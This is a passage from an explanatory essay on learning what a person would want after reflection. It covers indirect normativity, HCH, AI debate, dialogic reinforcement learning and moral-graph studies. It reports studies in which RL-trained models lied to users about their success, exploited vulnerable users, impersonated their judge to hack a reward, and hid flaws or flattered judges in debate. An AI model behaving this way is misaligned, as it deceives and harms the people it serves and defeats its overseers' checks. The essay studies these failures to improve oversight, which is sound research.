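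The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and tried instead to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained therapy model and the original.

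Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of these tasks with 11 models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were vulnerable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated vulnerable users than others, and compared this gap with the model's size:

| Task | Rank correlation between model size and the gap |
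|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice on trying something harmful | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists but exploited vulnerable users more in the other two tasks, where they had to infer vulnerability from how the user wrote instead of receiving an explicit description of the user's character. Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models could earn high ratings in the therapy task by giving good advice, so the training didn't force them to do harm. Most safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would become exploitative. The results don't show which trend would hold for today's largest models.

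Both experiments used language models to play the users, which may exaggerate the problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated people than with real ones. But real people also rate some harmful conversations highly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI could have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found that users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. Where the distortion had actually happened, ratings were still above average if users had come to believe something false, but well below average if their value judgements or actions had been distorted. People may therefore notice some of the harm in time to report it, but someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain.

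Removing approval from the reward might not stop a model from telling people what they already believe. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to a user who doesn't know how reliable it is on her topic. The company gains nothing directly from agreement. If the user checks answers at a constant rate, the company's best strategy is to exaggerate, moving its answers away from what she already believes. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the best strategy is to tell her what she believes, at least for some answers. Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes truthful answers the best strategy in this setting.

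## Reaching what the principal would say after reflection

An agent should not manipulate its principal's answers, but the principal would welcome some changes of mind. Henrik's answer about the juice would improve if he read the leaflet that comes with his medicine. His answer about the pizza might change if he thought it over for a month. If the agent is trying to learn an idealised preference, it needs those later answers, but it can only question Henrik as he is now.

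Suppose the principal reports her present view correctly 90% of the time, and careful reflection would reverse that view 20% of the time. Her answer to "A or B?" then matches her reflective view with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. In the original three-plan example, the value of the question falls from 3 to 1.4. Repeating the question would correct reporting errors, but it can't raise the agent's confidence about her reflective view above 80%. To do better, the agent has to predict where reflection would lead her or help her reflect.

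### Predicting the end of a long deliberation

Nick Bostrom's term for defining a goal through a procedure, instead of stating it, is *indirect normativity*. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a definition exact. As outlined in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the proposal starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain and specifies an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The simulated person has powerful computers to help, and the values they settle on become the target. The full definition is a program that, if run for an extremely long time, would output the value the agent should maximise. Christiano thought this was the first precise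 goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The agent only needs to estimate the program's output, so nobody has to run it. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as a person would realise it could learn about the output by watching people or asking them. Henrik's answers today would then be evidence about what the simulated Henrik would conclude.

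The procedure gives the right target only if centuries of reflection in those conditions would improve a person's judgement. Someone cut off from ordinary life for that long might go mad or become convinced of an appealing but mistaken view. As with an ideal advisor, we need a standard other than the procedure's own result to call that a failure. A defender can reply that the simulated person knows about these dangers and has plenty of time to guard against them. That makes failure less likely, but if the deliberation did fail, the definition would still count its conclusion as correct.

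The verdict may also depend on which arguments the person happens to hear, and in what order. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah agreed that someone who hears moral argument A but not B may end up with different life goals from someone who hears B but not A. Another participant hoped that the order of arguments would rarely change the goals he now considers most important. If it does change them, whoever writes the definition has to choose an order, and that choice partly determines the resulting values.

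If the simulated person tries to predict what the AI would do with each possible verdict, the AI may be able to steer the verdict towards something easy to maximise, which would make the learning process riggable. The obvious protection is a deliberation that neither takes input from the AI nor simulates it.

Christiano later proposed a version that stays closer to real life. The person today chooses who should decide tomorrow, usually herself after another day of safe, undisturbed thought. Whoever is chosen does the same, and the chain continues until someone is ready to evaluate outcomes. The AI now has to predict people living under its protection in futures it could bring about, which should be easier than predicting a brain in a strange environment. But someone late in the chain may discover that things went wrong early on. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different future in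 which she never exists, so she may keep quiet. Partly for this reason, Christiano doubted that the strong form of the proposal could work.

A reader of Shah's essay suggested a similar two-stage approach, in which the AI first learns how a person wants to live while she works out her values, and then learns her values only from lives lived that way. Shah pointed out that this assumes people are not mistaken about how they want their lives to go, and the reader agreed that he himself was almost certainly mistaken about this.

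### A person who consults copies of herself

Christiano's other definition replaces the centuries of thought with many people thinking briefly. Its name, HCH, stands for "Humans Consulting HCH":

HCH(question) = the person's answer when she can put further questions to HCH

Suppose Henrik is deciding whether to give up pizza. He could ask one copy of himself how much it raises his risk of a stroke and another how much he would miss it. Each copy could consult further copies, up to some limit. In 2016, Christiano called this arrangement, HCH, the best way he knew to precisely specify a person's enlightened judgement, though he added that it had plenty of problems.

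An agent can't copy Henrik, but developers could train a system to predict what he would say after consulting that same system. As its predictions improve, he gets better help, so the answers it learns to predict improve too. Christiano notes that this differs from predicting HCH directly. The trained system will generally be less accurate, but it is easier to build.

HCH reaches the target only if a long deliberation can be split into short pieces without losing anything. Some reflection doesn't seem to split this way. For example, Henrik's copies can list reasons and estimate risks, but none of them spends a month without pizza and finds out how he feels about it.

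Errors can also build up. If everyone consults three copies and the chain goes five levels below Henrik, 364 people contribute. If each has a 1% chance of making a mistake and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only 2.6% of the time. Asking several copies the same question would catch most random slips, but it wouldn't reveal the danger of the juice or anything else Henrik doesn't know, because the copies don't know it either. He could protect himself from misleading answers by being more guarded about what he asks, but Christiano points out that a more guarded person makes a less capable system.

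### Helping the principal judge through debate

Debate can bring in facts that the principal lacks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. After training, users need only the opening answer.

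One agent might argue for buying the juice because Henrik asks for it every week, and the other might reply that it interferes with his medicine. If the first then claimed that the warning applies only to other drugs, the second would point to a line in the leaflet that Henrik can read without knowing any pharmacology.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes this as a change in the agent's questions. Besides asking whether someone prefers A to B, the agent asks whether she does in light of a particular argument. On this account, the right answer to a hard question is what a person would say if someone had pointed out her biases and she had all knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. The essay presents debate as an attempt to approximate it, but expresses doubt that it is well defined for real people.

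Irving and colleagues' central premise is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one of their examples, Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, one too many. She must also say how many are below 500,000, so her count for at least one half of the range is wrong. Bob says which half, and she has to split it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

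A judge limited to quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct solution is easy to confirm. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since neither people nor trained models meet its assumptions.

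"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false answer at the start, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit.

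Debaters can appeal to a judge's prejudices. Suppose a judge picks a flattering answer over a correct one in 60% of debates. A debater trained to win will learn to give the flattering answer every time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may therefore improve the judgement of people above a certain ability but make weaker judges' biases worse. Irving and colleagues suggest using panels of judges, improving instructions and training, or identifying the questions that people judge badly.

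Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who shows that a question can't be settled, for instance because two holidays are too different to compare. A debater could therefore report that a principal has no single ranking, but judges would have to reward such reports sparingly, or debaters would claim ignorance on every question.

### What the theory of debate guarantees

A dishonest debater can also hide a flaw where nobody can find it. In experiments by Beth Barnes and others, debaters sometimes broke an easy question into claims so difficult that an honest opponent knew something was wrong but couldn't locate the mistake. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond with a debate in which Alice splits her claim into parts and Bob only estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then has to pick a part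 and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, and Bob wins if neither of them can find the flaw.

This protects the judge from hidden flaws, but it also makes some correct arguments lose. If a conclusion depends delicately on many parts of an argument, Bob can defeat it by giving each part a slightly low probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest Alice can win to cases where she has a *stable* argument, whose conclusion survives small changes in those probabilities. Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

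In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a simpler method for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers correctly support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random, with about a one in four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 support it, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the result, and his chance falls to one in 50. Under their rules, Bob can win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

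The number ρ measures how fragile an argument is, and it is 4 when Alice claims two thirds of the papers. Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level of the argument, so it is at least 1/ρ^d over d levels. If ρ is 4 and each claim splits into 99 parts over five levels, a complete check would cover about 9.5 billion parts, while Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate a few thousand times would make him nearly certain to catch it. But if a conclusion needs every one of 20 steps to be correct, ρ is 20 and sampling saves no work over checking every step.

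The new protocol also gives a stronger guarantee. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, on every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

Both sets of theorems assume that the black box answers the smallest questions correctly. This is reasonable for Henrik's juice, because he can read a leaflet. It is much less clear for the principal who cares about privacy and safety but has never weighed them against each other. The debaters can split her decision into smaller questions, but they also need an agreed rule for combining the answers, and she hasn't decided how to combine them. If framing affects her answers to the small questions, it will also affect the debate's conclusion.

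### Debates with real judges

Experiments with people have mostly used questions with known answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with advice from a single AI on factual claims about COVID-19. Debate made people's judgements more accurate, with the largest improvement (15.2%) among those who started with mainstream beliefs. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, while language models playing people with similar beliefs reached 78.5%.

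In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), about half the judges started with a correct general belief and half with a false one. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this result provides no evidence for the paper's claim that the benefit carried over.

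In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped AI judges on code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening verdict, and further rebuttals made no difference. They caution that the result may not extend to less clear-cut questions.

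Training with debate may also prevent some cheating. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained without an opponent learned tricks such as impersonating the judge, and its accuracy on new problems eventually declined. With debate training, accuracy stayed near its peak, although the difference was small.

Questions about values are harder to study because nobody can check whether the answers are correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. On a factual question, this could help people reach the right answer if the model's belief is accurate. If Henrik asks whether his health matters more than his pizza, the same effect could move him towards the model's opinion.

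### Dialogic reinforcement learning

Kosoy has sketched a design in which the agent learns by holding a dialogue with its user. She calls it dialogic reinforcement learning. Its standard of success is *subjective regret*, which compares the agent with one that knew everything the user knows. If h stands for the user's beliefs, including beliefs about his own values, then

subjective regret = (best value achievable, as judged by h) − (value of the agent's behaviour, as judged by h)

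Obedience is not enough to meet this standard. Suppose the juice is worth 1 to Henrik if it is harmless and −20 if it interferes with his medicine, and he thinks there is a 1% chance that it does. By his own beliefs, buying it at once has an expected value of 0.79. If checking the leaflet has no downside, checking first and buying the juice only if it is harmless has an expected value of 0.99. The agent should therefore check, and when it discovers that the juice interferes with the medicine, it should not buy it, even though Henrik was 99% sure that it was safe.

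This lets the agent act on conclusions Henrik hasn't reached, as long as his present beliefs, combined with the evidence, imply them. If he assigned the danger zero probability, the standard wouldn't require the agent to look for it. Henrik's limited ability to calculate doesn't have to limit the agent either, because he can have beliefs about the result of a computation that only the agent can carry out.

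To learn these beliefs, the agent asks the user questions in a formal language, for example about the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity. The language covers the world, the user's values, the dialogue itself and *corruption*, meaning anything that manipulates the user or spoils the information he gives. Since few people could read such questions, the agent adds an explanation in ordinary words. The user first judges whether the explanation is accurate, then answers the question if he can. The agent and user gradually build a shared vocabulary by defining new concepts in terms of ones they have already agreed on. The user can ask questions too, although the agent may withhold a description of the future that could corrupt him.

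A question can also manipulate the person who reads it. Kosoy's main protection is *quantilization*, which limits how hard the agent searches for the best question. The agent draws candidate questions from a fairly safe source, ranks them by usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction. Suppose one candidate in a million is malicious and the agent picks from the top 1%. Even if every malicious question ranks near the top, the chance of picking one is at most 1 in 10,000. An agent that always took the highest-ranked question might pick a malicious one every time.

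The method works only if useful questions are much easier to find than malicious ones, which Kosoy states as her key assumption. The risk also grows with the number of questions. In this example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 questions is malicious could be 10%. Kosoy therefore wants the agent to learn what corrupts the user and steer further away from it over time. The agent would also argue against its own explanations, as in a debate, to catch misleading ones.

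The agent's other actions also need safeguards, so it starts by following a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and departs from it only as it learns which actions are safe.

### Missing, changing and contradictory answers

Kosoy assumes little about the user's competence and deals with three kinds of imperfect answer:

- If the user can't answer some questions, the agent either assumes that the others are enough or aims for a weaker standard. The weaker standard compares it with an agent that knows every answer the user could give, instead of everything he knows.
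- If he changes his answer, the agent trusts the later one.
- If his answers contradict each other, the agent explains the contradiction and asks him to resolve it.

The agent can also predict an answer instead of asking for it.

An agent that trusts its principal's later answers has a reason to wait, but some decisions have deadlines. Suppose Henrik's agent must decide on Friday whether to sign a year's contract for low-salt meals. Henrik can change his mind until then. On Friday the agent explains the trade-offs between his possible answers and asks for a *committed answer*, which it will act on. If he changes his mind afterwards, the agent can't recover what he has already lost, but it should do the best that is still possible.

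In a later version, Kosoy dropped the separate commitment step. The agent instead uses the user's beliefs about how much their own judgement will improve, and waits if it expects the improvement to outweigh the loss from delay.

The later version treats the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with his own beliefs and values. This distinguishes a user who learns more about what he already values from one whose values change. Kosoy calls the first change legitimate and the second illegitimate, and the agent has a reason to encourage the first and avoid the second. This normative assumption is open to dispute, because protecting existing values can also prevent them from improving.

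Kosoy also describes a safeguard in case the whole design rests on a mistake. The agent assigns a small probability to the hypothesis that all its assumptions are wrong and it should shut down. If it estimates that an uncorrupted user would be likely enough to confirm that hypothesis later, it shuts down immediately. She acknowledges that this fails if the user would confirm it only after a disaster.

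### A game with fatal questions

To start studying the dialogue mathematically, Kosoy proposed a much simpler game. The agent has a list of actions, a list of queries and a list of explanations it can attach to them. It doesn't know which hypothesis describes the user's beliefs, but it has a prior probability for each. In each round it either asks a query or takes an action. Taking an action earns a reward between 0 and 1 and ends the game.

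Each query comes with an explanation, and the pair can be answerable, unanswerable or fatal. An answerable pair returns a number, such as the reward the user expects from an action, while an unanswerable pair returns nothing. A fatal pair represents a question that corrupts the user, and it ends the game with no reward. The same query can be answerable with one explanation and fatal with another.

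If we divide the values in the original three-plan example by 10, plan C is worth 0.6 and the agent can earn 1 if it learns whether A or B is better. Suppose it knows how likely each result of a query is, and that getting no answer tells it nothing about the target:

| Result of the query | Probability | What the agent does next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.7 | Carries out the better of A and B | 1 |
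| No answer | 0.2 | Carries out C | 0.6 |
| Fatal | 0.1 | Nothing, because the game is over | 0 |

Asking is worth 0.82 on average, compared with 0.6 for carrying out C at once. If the chance of no answer stays at 0.2, asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a fatal result is below 0.32. But an agent that needed seven answers, as in the binary search for one hidden value, would survive all seven queries only 48% of the time if each had a 10% chance of being fatal. With this risk, learning more of the target is no longer always better, even when nothing is deducted for asking.

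Kosoy left open what has to be true of the queries and hypotheses for an agent to earn close to the best possible reward with few questions. Some condition is clearly necessary, because if most queries are fatal and the agent can't tell which are safe, it shouldn't ask anything.

### Where the safety argument may fail

A guarantee about subjective regret holds only if the agent's prior includes an accurate model of the user's beliefs. Kosoy warns that real beliefs may be too complex for the prior to include such a model. The agent might then model those beliefs well enough to exploit some of the user's weaknesses, but not well enough to know that it shouldn't.

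She therefore adds a second requirement, that running the agent should be no worse than not running it. Let S be some future event, such as the arrival of a better assistant. The agent's *dangerousness* is

(value of following the baseline until S and the best policy afterwards) − (value of following the agent until S and the best policy afterwards)

where the user's beliefs determine both the values and the best policy. Suppose the baseline leads to a total of 100. The agent earns 5 more before the better assistant arrives, but uses up resources that would have been worth 20 afterwards. The second total is 85, so its dangerousness is 15. A comparison that stopped at S would have missed the loss.

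Kosoy thinks the agent could meet this requirement even with a poor prior by testing its predictions of the user's answers to randomly chosen questions. If it predicts 1,000 answers without a mistake, it can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below 0.3%, whatever prior it started with. It could then depart from the baseline only for actions that these tested predictions show to be safe.

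The first of her two doubts about this argument is that it treats the user's answers as if they came from a fixed or slowly changing list. She considers this probably unrealistic, since asking two ordinary questions in a different order may change the answers. She replies that if a user's beliefs have several equally plausible interpretations, any of them should be good enough. That seems too generous, since trusting the stated prices of Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambler could have cost him far more than trusting his choices.

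Her second doubt is about debate. The agent can test whether Henrik accepts an explanation, but it can't test every rebuttal that might change his mind, and a worst-case guarantee would have to cover all of them. Kosoy concedes that if dialogic reinforcement learning needs debate, the safety requirement seems impossible to meet. But without debate, the design loses its protection against misleading explanations.

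### Whether deliberation gives more stable or more widely endorsed answers

These proposals all assume that people give better answers when they have better conditions for thinking. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a representative sample of 500 Americans to test a method that relies on this assumption. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

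GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they paid attention to when making similar choices themselves. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about the personal experience behind it. For 97% of participants, the interview produced a "values card", a short list of things the person attends to because they matter in themselves.

Participants also read stories about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, so a value gains support when participants judge it wiser than a value that already has support.

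The ranking seemed to reflect relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes.

Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. The method scored higher than voting on short written principles on every relevant question about legitimacy.

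This is good evidence that people endorse the results of a guided interview, at least on the same day. It is weaker evidence that they became wiser, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people either way. Writing an equally convincing story for the opposite change would be one way to test this. They also acknowledge that the results might differ in other countries.

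In another check, participants saw a mix of values that other people had proposed, some for the participant's own scenario and some for the other two scenarios. They judged 38.2% of the first group and 38.3% of the second wise to apply. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations, but some may be broad enough to sound wise anywhere.

A principal's endorsement of an answer today also doesn't show that she will endorse it later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines moral preferences that change over time. An agent should give the latest answers more weight if the changes reflect a better-formed view, and average the answers if the changes are random. If a principal answers A three times and then B twice, giving the latest answers more weight favours B, while averaging favours A. The agent has to find out why she changed her answer, for instance by asking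 what she learned in between.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes judging a course of action by whether the person still supports it at a chosen later time. This test would catch decisions that people come to regret. But Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories would pass it, and the result can depend on when the agent asks.

Stable answers can be a poor guide too. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a language model on moral arguments. After training, it changed its verdict less often when they reversed the order of the options (6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%). But it sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). An agent that measured only consistency would have counted this training as a success, though people may respond differently to practice in moral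 argument.

A more direct test would be to give two groups of people the same arguments in opposite orders and ask for their views again months later. If both groups settled on the same answers, an agent would have some reason to treat those answers as what reflection leads to. If each group kept the view it had heard argued for first, the agent would have to choose between the two views, and asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help it choose.
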